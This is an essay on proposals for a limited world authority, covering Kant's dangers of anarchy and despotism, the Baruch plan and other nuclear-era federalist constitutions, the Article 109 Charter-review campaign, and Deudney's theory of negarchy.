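# Designs for a Limited World Authority: Listed Powers, Federal Checks and Whether They Would Hold

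## What is a bounded world authority, and which dangers is it meant to avoid?

A bounded world authority is a body whose decisions bind all or nearly all states, but whose founders have limited what it can decide, what means it can use or how long it lasts. An inspectorate for weapons material would be one example. Its staff could enter any laboratory, reactor or storage site in any country, search it without notice, and take away plutonium, enriched uranium or dangerous pathogens. They could not do anything else, such as raise taxes, settle a border dispute or tell a country how to run its schools.

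No bounded world authority exists, but in the 1990s Iraq was subject to something like one. The UN Security Council's Resolution 687 (1991), which followed Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, cited reports that Iraq had tried to acquire materials for a nuclear weapons programme. A scholarly note on the later *Resolution 1441* recounts that the ceasefire terms obliged Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction unconditionally and set up a special commission to inspect sites there with the International Atomic Energy Agency. A new commission replaced it in 1999, and according to the Arms Control Association, the Council required Iraq to give the new teams "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access".

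The Council could make such demands of Iraq because Iraq had just lost a war. A worldwide inspectorate would need the same access in Washington, Moscow and Beijing without having won a war against any of them. A body strong enough to search a great power's laboratories against that power's will could also use its strength for other purposes, and it would be hard to confine it to inspections.

### The vocabulary

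"World authority" is the broadest term, covering any body whose decisions bind all or nearly all states on at least one subject, whether or not it is a state. The Security Council qualifies because the UN Charter obliges members to carry out its decisions. A world state would have much more power, with a monopoly on legitimate force across the whole planet like the one a nation state has within its borders. Dante's universal monarch, supreme over every other ruler, is an early conception of a world state.

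"World government" is a less precise phrase. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) notes that some scholars use it to mean a formal world state and others a much looser system. The political scientist Richard Falk set a fairly demanding minimum, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) quotes: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party, complete disarmament of states, a global legislature able to enforce its laws, and some central leadership. The weapons inspectorate would meet none of these conditions in full.

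A union of states can be a federation or a confederation. In a federation, the central authority acts directly on individuals, and members normally may not leave. The United States since 1789 is the standard case. In a confederation, the centre acts mainly through the members, who normally may leave. The American states before 1787 are an example, and many scholars would still include the European Union, though it is a hybrid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Federalism* (2003) lists other typical features of a confederation: members can veto many decisions, the centre has no revenue or electorate of its own, and members delegate powers to it without giving them up permanently. If a laboratory broke the rules, a federal inspectorate would prosecute its director, while a confederal one would ask the director's government to do so.

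Enumerated powers are a closed list of what an authority may do, with everything else left to its members. The US Constitution has such a list for Congress, which includes coining money and declaring war. Subsidiarity is the rule that a higher level acts only where lower levels cannot achieve the aim well enough. The Confucian philosopher Mencius taught a version of it in the fourth century BC, in which the family cares for those who cannot care for themselves, the community steps in if the family cannot, and the ruler steps in only if the community cannot. A list settles in advance which subjects the authority may act on, while under subsidiarity somebody must have the right to decide in each case whether the higher level may act.

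Separation of powers means that different bodies make rules, enforce them and judge disputes about them. An assembly would decide which materials to forbid, the inspectors would carry out searches, and a court would hear a laboratory's request to get its samples back.

### War without a common authority

Immanuel Kant's 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace* is the usual starting point because it describes both of the dangers that a bounded authority should avoid. It argues that states with no common authority over them are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, because the threat never goes away. They have no court to go to, so "each is the judge of his own case". Winning a war doesn't settle who was right, and a peace treaty leaves states free to find a pretext for the next war. Kant thought the rational way out was the one that individuals took when they formed states. Nations would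 give up their lawless freedom, accept public laws backed by force, and form a growing state of nations that eventually included everyone.

Thomas Hobbes had used the same picture of lawless individuals a century and a half earlier but declined to extend it to states. He thought that states protect the industry of their subjects, so disorder among states does not bring the misery that disorder among individuals does. How strong this argument is depends on how much damage a war can do. Drawing on early work by Daniel Deudney, the international relations theorist Alexander Wendt argued that nuclear weapons have made states about as vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals were, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Albert Einstein and others called for a world government with control of offensive weapons after 1945 for the same reason. The same reasoning also applies to any technology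 with which one state, or one careless laboratory, could cause a catastrophe far beyond its borders.

Some critics doubt that the danger calls for an authority at all. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin argues that a handful of major powers can often solve a global problem by agreement. He cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which sharply reduced ozone-destroying pollution without a world government to enforce it. He also notes that the United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China emit most greenhouse gases, so an agreement among the five would achieve a lot even if smaller states refused to join.

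That argument is good for harms that add up but much weaker for an engineered pathogen, where a single state outside the agreement may be enough to cause the disaster. The case for a world authority is therefore strongest on a short list of subjects, which is one reason to prefer a bounded authority to a general one.

### Despotism with no rival and no refuge

Kant also feared that if one power absorbed the others into a universal monarchy, the result would be a "soulless despotism" and the "graveyard of freedom". He thought such a monarchy would be weak, because laws lose their force as the territory under them grows, and that it would eventually collapse into anarchy. That prediction relied on the conditions of 1795, when orders travelled no faster than a horse or a ship, so a modern reader cannot count on a world despotism being temporary.

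Twenty years earlier, in the first volume of *The History of the Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776), Edward Gibbon had described how a divided world helps people under a bad ruler. A tyrant in modern Europe had to reckon with the example and censure of other rulers, the advice of allies and the fear of enemies. His victims could escape across a border and find a new living, the freedom to complain and perhaps the means of revenge. Rome had no such border within reach, so the world became "a safe and dreary prison" for an emperor's enemies, in which "to resist was fatal, and it was impossible to fly". Even an exile on the frozen banks of the Danube remained in the emperor's power.

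Somin makes the same argument with twentieth-century cases. Foreign armies destroyed Nazi Germany, and the example of freer and richer neighbours helped bring down the communist governments of Eastern Europe. A world despotism would face neither threat. Citing the economist Bryan Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008), Somin adds that it might also have better tools for staying in power, including longer lives for its rulers, loyalty screening for their successors, and surveillance good enough to catch a conspiracy early.

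Such permanence is usually called lock-in, which means that an institution or a set of values can no longer be changed for a very long time. *What Is Lock-In*, a survey of definitions, quotes the researcher Lukas Finnveden, who says a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold "for a very large amount of time". The term is neutral, covering mild cases such as the QWERTY keyboard and welcome ones such as a permanent ban on slavery. Writers on world government worry about the lock-in of a bad regime, and several think that AI makes it more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime can never be sure of its human supporters, but could much more easily make AI supporters permanently loyal. With their help, and with no competing states, the constitution of a global government might last for an extremely long time.

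Somin imagines a democratic world government with a 1 percent chance of falling to dictatorship in any given year, and mistakenly puts the chance of a fall within a century at 37 percent. That is the chance that the government survives the century (0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37). The chance of a fall is about 63 percent, which makes Somin's argument stronger.

But countries have often fallen to dictators and recovered, and the calculation leaves out recovery. Suppose that each year a free government falls to dictatorship with probability *p*, and a dictatorship gives way to free government with probability *r*. In the long run, the share of years spent under dictatorship approaches *p*/(*p* + *r*). If *p* is 1 percent and *r* is 2 percent, so that a dictatorship lasts fifty years on average, the share is one third. If removing the neighbours, exiles and rivals cut *r* to 0.1 percent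 while *p* stayed the same, the share would rise to about 91 percent.

Nobody knows the real rates, and treating them as constant is a simplification. Somin guesses that, even under a world government, the probability of global totalitarianism within a century or two is far below 50 percent. The comparison is still useful because it shows why scale matters. Limits on power fail fairly often in single countries, but the damage is usually finite because people and forces outside the country help to repair it. At world scale there is no outside, so either the limits have to be better than any country has achieved so far, or the design has to preserve something like an outside.

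### What Kant's league gave up

Kant proposed a league of free states instead of a world republic, which he thought states would refuse to join even if they saw the logic of it. Each member would have a representative government that kept the executive apart from the legislature. The league would protect its members' freedom, but it would have no dominion over them and no laws it could force them to obey. Kant called it a "negative surrogate" for the world republic and admitted that there would be a constant danger of hostile passions breaking loose again. Readers still disagree about whether the league was his final goal or a transitional stage, as the philosopher Jürgen Habermas reads it.

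Either way, the league avoids despotism because it cannot compel governments to do anything. It therefore could not run the weapons inspectorate, since a government that did not want inspectors would refuse to let them in.

An older plan did include compulsion. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed that the princes of Europe form an irrevocable alliance, with a permanent congress to judge their disputes, and that all of them make war together on any member who defied it. The alliance would also have put down rebellions inside member states, so it would have protected princes from their subjects as much as from war. Jean-Jacques Rousseau admired the plan's logic and worked out what it would require. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his conditions were that every major power must belong, the common laws must bind, the joint forces must be stronger than any single state,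 and secession must be illegal. Each condition makes the authority more effective but also removes something a member could use to resist it. Rousseau wondered whether such a league was "more to be desired or feared".

A bounded authority is meant to combine Saint-Pierre's enforcement on a few subjects with Kant's freedom on the rest. Deudney later sought to avoid the choice between enforcement and freedom through "negarchy", an order in which the parts restrain one another and no one commands.

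### Where the limits can sit

Designers have put limits on a central authority in three places: on paper, in the distribution of force and money, and in time.

Limits on paper are lists of powers, guaranteed rights, and courts to uphold both. They are easy to set up, precise, and open for anyone to read. Their weakness is that somebody has to interpret them, and in federations this is often a federal court. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rulings of such courts have often shifted power to the centre, even where the constitution forbids either level of government to change the division of powers alone. Somin adds that paper safeguards tend to give way in emergencies, and cites the growth of central power in the United States, Canada and Australia. The Cato Institute essay concedes that federalism has in many cases kept governments less centralised than they would otherwise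 have become.

An authority can be limited by making it depend on its members for force and money. The inspectors might be unarmed and have to borrow troops from member states whenever a government refused them entry, and the members might approve their budget one year at a time. Montesquieu saw this as the great merit of a confederation, whose members pool enough strength for defence and can still check an abuse of power in any one of them.

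Limiting the central authority may leave it too weak to do its job. The American confederation of 1781 could not enforce its laws or secure trade between the states. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison concluded that a government responsible for defence needs ample power over it, and that the safeguard should lie in how the people compose that government. They also warned that member vetoes would bring "tedious delays" and constant intrigue. If inspectors had to bargain for troops before each search, a violator would have plenty of time to move the material.

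An authority can be limited in time by an expiry date or a right of exit. The inspectorate's mandate might lapse after twenty years unless the members renewed it, or a state might be free to withdraw on a year's notice. A right of exit is a strong protection against an authority that abuses its power, but it is equally useful to a government that wants to build the forbidden weapon, and it is hard to write a clause that only honest states can use. Even with an exit clause, whether a state could really leave would depend on the soldiers and money it still had when it tried.

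## What did the federalists of the nuclear era propose?

Between 1939 and 1966 a number of Americans drafted designs for a limited world authority, often clause by clause. Some wanted it to control a single technology, and others wanted a federal republic with a president, a currency and an army. Most tried to limit the authority by listing its powers and stating that all others stayed with the members.

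### The plans

Clarence Streit, a newspaper correspondent who had covered attempts at international organisation for most of a decade, proposed in *Union Now* (1939) a federal union of fifteen democracies, including the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Sweden. The union would have five powers: to grant a common citizenship, conduct defence and foreign policy, regulate trade, issue money and run communications. Other countries could join as they became democracies, until the union covered the world.

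The union would have been too strong for anyone to challenge, though it would not have been a world authority at first. According to *What This Book Is About*, the opening chapter of a later edition, the fifteen had nearly 300 million citizens and governed nearly half of mankind. The rest of the people they governed lived in colonies. The union would have taken over these colonies and prepared them for self-government, but their people would have had no vote in the meantime. Most of the union's inhabitants would therefore have had no say in how it used its five powers.

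The atomic bomb led to a plan for an international authority over atomic energy alone. As the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* recounts, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson chaired an American committee on the subject in early 1946. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, with Robert Oppenheimer as its physicist, wrote the proposal. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended an international Atomic Development Authority that would own or run every dangerous step in the production of atomic energy. Bernard Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, presented a version of it to the United Nations that June, adding punishments that no great power could veto.

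Robert Hutchins, the chancellor of the University of Chicago, led a committee that wanted far more than this. After nearly two years of work, Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues (1948) described a Federal Republic of the World in *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution*, and wrote in the preamble that "the age of nations must end".

In the US House, 111 members co-sponsored Concurrent Resolution 64 in 1949. It would have made it a goal of American foreign policy to develop the UN into a world federation with "definite and limited powers adequate to preserve peace" (reprinted in Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, *A History of Global Governance*, 2020). The sponsors did not list the powers, and Congress never adopted the resolution.

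Grenville Clark, a New York lawyer, and Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, supplied the missing clauses in 1958 with a rewritten UN Charter. In *World Peace through World Law*, Clark and Sohn (1966) offered this plan alongside an alternative, a new organisation that governments could set up by treaty if they could not agree to change the Charter.

| | Streit, 1939 | Baruch, 1946 | Hutchins and colleagues, 1948 | Clark–Sohn plan, 1958–66 |
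|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Citizenship, defence and foreign affairs, trade, money, communications | Atomic energy only, from the mine onwards | Nineteen headings, including peace, borders, taxes, credit, transport and migration | Disarmament and the prevention of war |
| Legislature | House by population; Senate with two to ten seats per state | None; a technical agency within the UN | Council of 99, chosen by a Convention that voters elect by population | Elected General Assembly, with one to thirty seats per country |
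| Force | Union army, navy and air force; states keep militias | No army; penalties without a veto | Federal forces under seven Guardians, who also cap national militias | Peace force of 200,000 to 600,000; no national armies |
| Revenue | Union taxes, including income tax | Left to negotiation | Federal taxes and a World Bank | At most 2 percent of gross world product |
| Left to members | All powers not listed | Safe atomic work under licence, and all other subjects | All powers not delegated or prohibited | All powers not listed |
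| Amendment | Majority of the union's voters | Left to negotiation | Two-thirds of the Council, the high court and the Convention | Easier than under the UN Charter |

### What the lists allowed

The number of powers on a list is a poor measure of how much authority it grants. Streit listed only five, but they included most of what the US federal government did at the time, and his union could tax and police individuals without going through their governments. It could also make all laws "necessary and proper" for securing the rights of man, of the union and of the states.

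He argued that this would mean less government overall. He thought nations centralised because they had to arm and compete with one another. If they handed the five powers to a union with no serious rival, that pressure would ease and they could leave more to localities and individuals. He also thought the union's people and resources would be too diverse and scattered for any demagogue to seize it.

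The amendment clause weakens the protection of the powers that the constitution reserved to the states. Once two-thirds of each house and three of the five members of the executive had proposed a change, a simple majority of those voting across the union could adopt it. A state's consent was necessary only for changes to its language or its form of democratic government. The United States would have held about 45 percent of the seats in the lower house. The reserved powers therefore depended on the voters of the largest members. Most of the draft was copied from the US Constitution, but that document requires three-quarters of the states to ratify an amendment.

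Hutchins and colleagues also reserved undelegated powers to the states, but they delegated so much that little was left to reserve. Their world government would have the final say on new states and border changes, and would supervise migration laws. It would take over, at a fair price, any business that restrictive practices had turned into a transnational monopoly. One of the nineteen headings was the "progressive fulfillment" of a declaration of rights and duties, which includes a right to release from poverty and makes earth, water, air and energy the common property of mankind. A government with that mandate could probably claim authority over any economic question.

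The committee designed the offices more carefully than the powers. A president would serve one six-year term, and the successor would have to come from a different region of the world. A Tribune of the People would defend minorities against the government. The Convention would give that post to the runner-up in the vote so that the majority could not simply install its own candidate.

Yet the same president would be chief justice of the high court, appoint its sixty other judges and chair the Chamber of Guardians, which would have exclusive control of the armed forces. The Council could block a judge by a two-thirds vote, but the president could overrule it with the support of two-thirds of the sitting judges. In an emergency, the government could suspend freedom of speech, assembly and travel for six months at a time, with no limit on renewals. The Guardians would propose the emergency,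 and two-thirds of both the Council and the court would have to agree. The same procedure could give the president extraordinary powers. This requirement is a weak barrier because the president would appoint the court's judges.

Clark and Sohn limited their proposed world authority with numerical caps as well as a list of powers. China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States would have had thirty representatives each in the General Assembly, and the smallest countries one each. No country could supply more than 3 percent of the peace force, so the five permanent members of the Security Council together could have supplied at most 15 percent. A ceiling on revenue is easier to police than a phrase like "necessary and proper" because anyone can calculate whether the authority has exceeded it. But an authority under such a ceiling could still be large, since 2 percent of today's world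 output is more than $2 trillion a year.

The historian Joseph Baratta describes the rest of the design in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*. Countries would disarm in steps over ten years until only the peace force had military weapons, though it might not have been able to stop a large state from rearming. The General Assembly would take over responsibility for peace, and an Executive Council without a veto would replace the Security Council. World courts could try individuals, including heads of government. The two lawyers listed few powers for the organisation in 1958, but they made the Charter easier to amend so that more could be added.

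### One subject, from the mine to the reactor

Acheson's consultants concluded that inspection alone could not enforce a promise to use atomic energy only for peace while rival nations carried out the dangerous work themselves. If countries kept their own mines and plants, inspectors would have to judge whether each plant was serving its stated purpose, even though the same uranium and much the same machinery could be used for peace or for weapons.

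*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed that the Authority mine and refine all uranium and thorium, own the stockpiles, and build, own and run the plants that made material usable in bombs. Any national uranium mine would then be illegal, whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to establish anybody's intentions. In the report's words, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The report argued that somebody might hide one mine or one plant, but not the whole chain of works needed for a serious weapons programme.

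Nations and companies would keep the safer work under licence. They could run small research reactors, make isotopes for medicine and industry, and later build power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, altered to make it hard to use in a bomb. Baruch warned that the public had overestimated this safeguard. The Authority's scientists would visit licensed laboratories as colleagues and advisers, and would notice anything odd while there. The consultants expected this to work better than a police agency, partly because good scientists would want to join the Authority.

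The list covered only one subject, but the powers over it went deeper than any in Streit's constitution. The safeguards could also extend to new materials. Only the Authority would study atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if another material turned out to be dangerous. The consultants wanted the charter to define which activities were clearly dangerous and which were clearly safe, but they left open whether the member governments, a UN body such as the Security Council, or the Authority itself would rule on the cases in between.

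The most original part of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* was its protection against abuse, which relied on the location of the plants rather than on a court. Its chapter on organisation admitted that the Authority could never defend its plants against the country where they stood, and that a UN guard would be "little more than a token". It proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world in a strategic balance. If one country seized the plants on its soil, everyone would know at once, the others would have similar plants on theirs, and the seizing country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to matter in a war.

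This balance is an early example of a self-enforcing limit, one that lasts because anyone who might break it expects to lose by doing so. But the plan would also put reactors in countries that had never had one, and those countries could seize them. It would work only if a year's warning gave other countries enough time to respond. The balance also protected countries from one another better than it protected them from the Authority, although the Authority had no army and so posed little military threat.

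### Peace alone, or peace with justice

Federalists called a plan minimalist if it gave the world authority only the powers needed to prevent war, and maximalist if it added economic and social powers. Baratta classes the Clark–Sohn plan as minimalist and the Chicago draft as maximalist. He also classes Streit's union as maximalist although it listed only five powers, which makes sense because those powers went beyond preventing war.

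Minimalists thought that demanding a long list of powers would prevent any authority from being created. According to Lopez-Claros and colleagues, Clark was among those who believed that unless governments agreed on well-defined powers they were willing to yield, nothing adequate to keep the peace would appear in their time. Minimalists also feared that a maximalist government, if one were created, could tax, regulate and redistribute across a disarmed world, and that a country that lost the vote would have no army to help it refuse.

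Maximalists thought that an authority with a short list of powers would end up enforcing the status quo. Hutchins and colleagues wrote that "peace and justice stand or fall together". If they were right, an authority with power over war alone would protect whatever borders and distribution of wealth existed at disarmament. Peoples with a serious grievance could no longer go to war and would have no legislature to appeal to. The authority would have to suppress them, and it could become despotic without exceeding its listed powers.

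The drafts support both sides. Clark and Sohn found that they could not leave justice out, so they added a World Development Authority to reduce poverty and a World Equity Tribunal to recommend settlements of political disputes that no court could decide by applying existing law. The tribunal would have fifteen members, elected for life. Baratta notes that they used the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians as an example. If four-fifths of the General Assembly accepted a recommendation, it became binding, and the organisation could enforce it with economic and military sanctions. Imposing a territorial settlement on an unwilling country is a much larger power than counting its missiles. The Chicago draft also supports the minimalists' fear about ratification, since neither Washington nor Moscow was likely to let a world government supervise its migration laws.

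The maximalist argument is strongest against general disarmament, which takes away a country's last means of redress. It is weaker against control of a single technology. A country that gave up its uranium mines in 1946 would still have had an army, and would not have needed a tribunal to replace it. But Baruch did not think that control could stop at one weapon. In the speech introducing his plan for atomic energy, he told the UN that before a country gave up its winning weapons, it would need a guarantee against bacteriological weapons and gas too, and perhaps "against war itself".

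### Why the Baruch plan failed

The consultants had avoided the question of enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch thought the plan was worthless without enforcement. He listed five offences, which ranged from possessing a bomb to interfering with the Authority's work, and asked for immediate and certain penalties. Under the Charter, any of the five permanent members could veto action against itself or a friend. Baruch wanted an exception for atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which was too soon for long debates.

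Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with his own proposal. The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), reported that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Measures to make sure countries obeyed would come afterwards. Gromyko also refused any change to the veto.

Part of the disagreement was about the order of events. Baruch's plan would take effect in stages, with the United States halting bomb production and disposing of its stock only after controls were working. The Soviet Union would therefore have to let foreign surveyors in and give up its uranium while the Americans still had their weapons. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, called the plan a device for keeping the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers. Gromyko's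 proposal reversed the order, so the Americans would have to destroy their bombs before finding out whether anyone else was making them. They would not accept those terms while their troops were leaving Europe and the Soviet army was still there.

Voting was the other difficulty. The Department of Energy history points out that most members of the General Assembly in 1946 leaned towards the United States, and that the veto protected the Soviet Union from being outvoted. Keeping the list of powers short did not reassure the Soviet government, because it expected to lose every argument about how to use them.

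Both sides made small formal concessions. In November, Molotov persuaded Stalin to accept permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the veto applied. In December, Baruch submitted a text, which Gromyko forwarded to Moscow (Gromyko 1946, *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*). Baruch's text required the Authority to interfere as little as possible in national economies, but it still required unhindered access for inspectors and a promise by the permanent members not to shield a violator. French, Dutch and Australian delegates had tried to move the talks to technical questions, where agreement seemed easier, but Baruch's team kept returning to the veto.

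The veto probably mattered less than the time they spent on it suggests. Punishing a great power for building a bomb would have meant going to war with it, and no voting rule could have made that war easier to fight or avoid.

On 31 December 1946 the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. They went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. Better drafting would probably not have saved them. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. A Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. But American officials never considered concessions on the Authority or the stages, so nobody learned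 how the Soviet government would have responded to a better offer.

General disarmament had one more chance in September 1961, when American and Soviet negotiators reached the McCloy–Zorin agreement, a set of principles that included inspection without a veto and a UN peace force. Baratta credits the Clark–Sohn plan with some influence on the disarmament movement of those years. He blames the agreement's collapse on the insecurities of a world without order, and then on the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy's assassination and the Vietnam War.

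### Niebuhr's objection

Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian and strong supporter of the Cold War policy of containment, thought the federalists had misunderstood what governments do. In "The Illusion of World Government", a 1949 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he argued that people do not create governments by agreeing on a document, and that a government has only limited power to turn its subjects into a community. Laws work because most people already feel bound to one another and obey without a policeman present. A police force can deal with a few offenders, but it cannot hold together a society whose main parts distrust each other.

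The federalists' favourite precedent was the American founding, and Niebuhr used it against them. The thirteen states had already fought a war together and shared a language and a legal tradition when they wrote the Constitution to form a "more perfect" union. He granted that the world had some ties, such as trade, the fear of destruction and a faint sense of mutual obligation, but he thought them far too weak to support a government.

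The federalists replied that institutions and loyalties strengthen each other. Streit had anticipated the objection ten years earlier. He wrote that the men of Maine would fight for Texas as part of their own union but would refuse to promise the same to an independent Texas. Their sense of obligation depended on the political tie. He also pointed to Switzerland and Canada, where people who spoke different languages had lived under one federal government.

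The reply is fair, but Streit concedes a good deal to Niebuhr in his choice of members. He wanted to begin with fifteen democracies because they were already close, and in the later edition of his book he stresses that none of them had fought another for more than a century. He left the Soviet Union for later. His other examples included the Union of South Africa, which kept most of its people from voting, and the United States, which fought a civil war seventy-four years after writing its constitution.

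Niebuhr's objection is strongest against the Chicago draft, since people must feel they have a lot in common before they will let strangers tax them and redistribute the proceeds. An agency that owns uranium mines requires much less fellow feeling. It does require each great power to trust the others not to use the agency against it, and the great powers did not have that trust in 1946.

### Later designs and the Charter campaign

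Some later plans look more like a confederation. *A Constitution for a Federal World Government* (2018), by University of Minnesota professor Joseph Schwartzberg, is a polished version of a draft he wrote in Paris in 1955. Its list of twenty-one powers is longer than the Chicago committee's, and the legislature may create any new organs it thinks necessary. But the authority taxes member nations rather than individuals, each nation chooses its own delegation to the legislature, and nations have a right to secede.

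He also weighted votes differently. The legislature has about a thousand votes, half of them shared out by population and half by ability to pay:

votes = 500 × (share of population) + 500 × (share of ability to pay)

A country with 18 percent of the members' people and 4 percent of their ability to pay, roughly India's position today, would get 90 + 20 = 110 votes. One with 4 percent of the people and 25 percent of the ability to pay, roughly like the United States, would get 20 + 125 = 145. Both would sit permanently on the eleven-member Executive Council, as any nation with a tenth of the votes does. A nation that fails to pay its full taxes for two years loses votes in proportion to the debt, unless the legislature decides that the failure was beyond its control. The formula gives rich countries a reason to join that seats by population alone would not, but it gives each person in a poor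 country less weight.

The "Second United Nations Charter", a blueprint that the economist Augusto Lopez-Claros and others are promoting, descends more directly from the Clark–Sohn plan. The Global Governance Forum's *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter* cover disarmament, a parliamentary assembly and funding at a fixed proportion of national income, with the European Union as a model. The Global Challenges Foundation's related *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* proposes a standing force of 500,000 to 1,000,000 volunteers, with an upper limit well above Clark and Sohn's 600,000.

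Supporters of such plans hope to use Article 109 of the UN Charter, which allows a conference to review the whole document. According to the Fiker Institute's *Reforming the UN Charter* (2026), Lopez-Claros told a meeting on reform that seventeen states accepted the Charter in 1945 only because it provided for a review within ten years, which they understood as an implicit promise to end the veto. The American delegate John Foster Dulles also acknowledged that the promise of a review had made acceptance possible, as quoted in Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter*. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a conference, according to the Minderoo Foundation's announcement of its A$1.7 million pledge to the campaign, but none has ever met.

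A coalition of civil society groups began that campaign on 22 September 2025, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA*. Democracy Without Borders reports that the Club de Madrid, a forum of more than a hundred former heads of state and government, has joined. Peace Magazine's *A Bold Campaign to Confront Global Crisies* (2026) names President Lula of Brazil and the former Irish president Mary Robinson among its supporters. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* calls for a group of friendly governments in 2026, a General Assembly vote in 2027 and preparations from 2028 to 2030.

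By the middle of 2026 the work was still preliminary. In June the Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (2026) argued that a better way of negotiating could get round the deadlock among the powers. Amending the Charter is harder than calling a review conference, because the veto does not apply to the decision to hold one, but any amendment must be ratified by two-thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Radio Free's *A Bold Campaign to Confront Global Crises* (2025), which supports the campaign, concedes that a review could also end with an amendment that takes powers away from the UN.

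## How does Deudney's theory try to avoid both anarchy and a world state?

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that nuclear weapons call for a union whose members restrain one another and in which nobody, including the union itself, holds weapons ready to fire. Most federalists of the 1940s assumed that a world authority would have to be some kind of state, and then looked for ways to restrain it. Deudney thinks they had the order wrong, because people need protection from violence and a state is only one way to provide it. In his view, states did so tolerably well while weapons were scarce and slow.

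### Violence and the size of governments

Deudney calls his approach republican security theory and sets it out at length in *Bounding Power* (2007). "Republican" refers to an old tradition of thought about limiting power. In *Theory Talk #60*, an interview about his work, he defines republics as associations based on popular sovereignty, in which mutual limits restrain power for the good of the people generally. Their main task is to keep people safe from physical violence.

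The theory covers deaths at the hands of both neighbours and governments, so it addresses both dangers that Kant described. John Locke compared them in a passage that Deudney cites in his article *The Philadelphian system* (1995). Locke thought it much worse to be at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others than of 100,000 separate men.

In Deudney's theory, how much government people need depends on how easily they can destroy one another. He calls this violence interdependence, and Theory Talks lists his four degrees of it: absent, weak, strong and intense. Two peoples on opposite sides of an ocean that neither can cross have none. Two kingdoms whose armies march on foot can do each other serious harm, but walls, mountains and distance give the defender time. Deudney thinks people can tolerate anarchy under those conditions, though it may be nasty. Once they can destroy one another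 quickly and almost completely, they need a government over the whole area in which they can do so.

Better weapons and faster transport keep enlarging that area. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (2024), Deudney says ballistic missiles are about 10,000 times faster than trains. That is too high, since a missile at 25,000 kilometres an hour is only about 300 times faster than a train at 80. Even so, that increase cuts a six-day journey to about half an hour.

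The idea fills a gap, because realists in international relations write about violence, while liberals write about interdependence, by which they mostly mean trade and institutions. Its weak point is that the four degrees have no unit of measurement. The line between "strong" and "intense" is therefore a matter of judgement, and it is tempting to draw it in hindsight, after a terrible war. Nuclear weapons are easy to classify, because the largest nuclear powers could plainly ruin each other in an afternoon.

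### Negarchy

Scholars usually place political orders on a line from anarchy to hierarchy, so moving away from one means moving towards the other. Deudney turns the line into a triangle by adding negarchy, in which mutual restraint leaves no one in command or free to attack. For example, if two officers each hold one of the keys needed to launch a missile, neither can launch it alone or turn the other's key.

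On Deudney's triangle, a limited world authority can be strict without being powerful, whereas on a line from anarchy to a world state it would be a weak state somewhere in the middle. Its members might have to accept inspectors in every plant, even though the body that sends the inspectors has almost no means of hurting anyone.

Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes, the classic theorists of sovereignty, would have called this incoherent, since they thought that somebody in a political order must hold final authority. Republican theorists answer that the people as a whole keep sovereignty and lend parts of their authority to separate bodies, none of which is sovereign.

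Negarchy also has a more practical weakness, which is that it is better at preventing action than at taking it. Deudney quotes the American politician John C. Calhoun, who held that the power to stop an action makes a constitution and the power to act makes a government. Vetoes work well where doing nothing is usually safe, as with a missile that cannot be launched unless the two officers agree. They would work much less well for controlling an epidemic, because the disease would spread while the veto holders argued.

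### The Philadelphian system

Deudney's main historical example is the United States from 1787 to 1861, which he calls the Philadelphian system after the city where delegates drafted the Constitution. He argues in *The Philadelphian system* that it was neither a state in the usual sense nor a system of states, because the union had no monopoly of legitimate violence and its members had too little autonomy to count as independent countries. Alexis de Tocqueville, who visited in the 1830s, saw two almost independent governments and "twenty-four small sovereign nations".

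The Constitution let Congress declare war and raise an army, but not fund the army for more than two years at a time. The states kept their militias and appointed their officers. Each state legislature chose two senators, whatever the state's population. James Madison described this equal vote as a way to preserve the states' remaining sovereignty.

The union could enforce its laws with militia from the states. When farmers in western Pennsylvania rebelled against a whiskey tax in 1794, President Washington put down the rebellion with about 13,000 militiamen from four states. But in 1786, militiamen in western Massachusetts had refused to act against a rebellion of debtors, and alarm at their refusal won support for a stronger union. Soldiers who can refuse orders protect against a tyrant, but they can also leave a lawful government unable to enforce its laws.

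The union had no monopoly of force, but it had its own army, which it used often, above all against Native nations.

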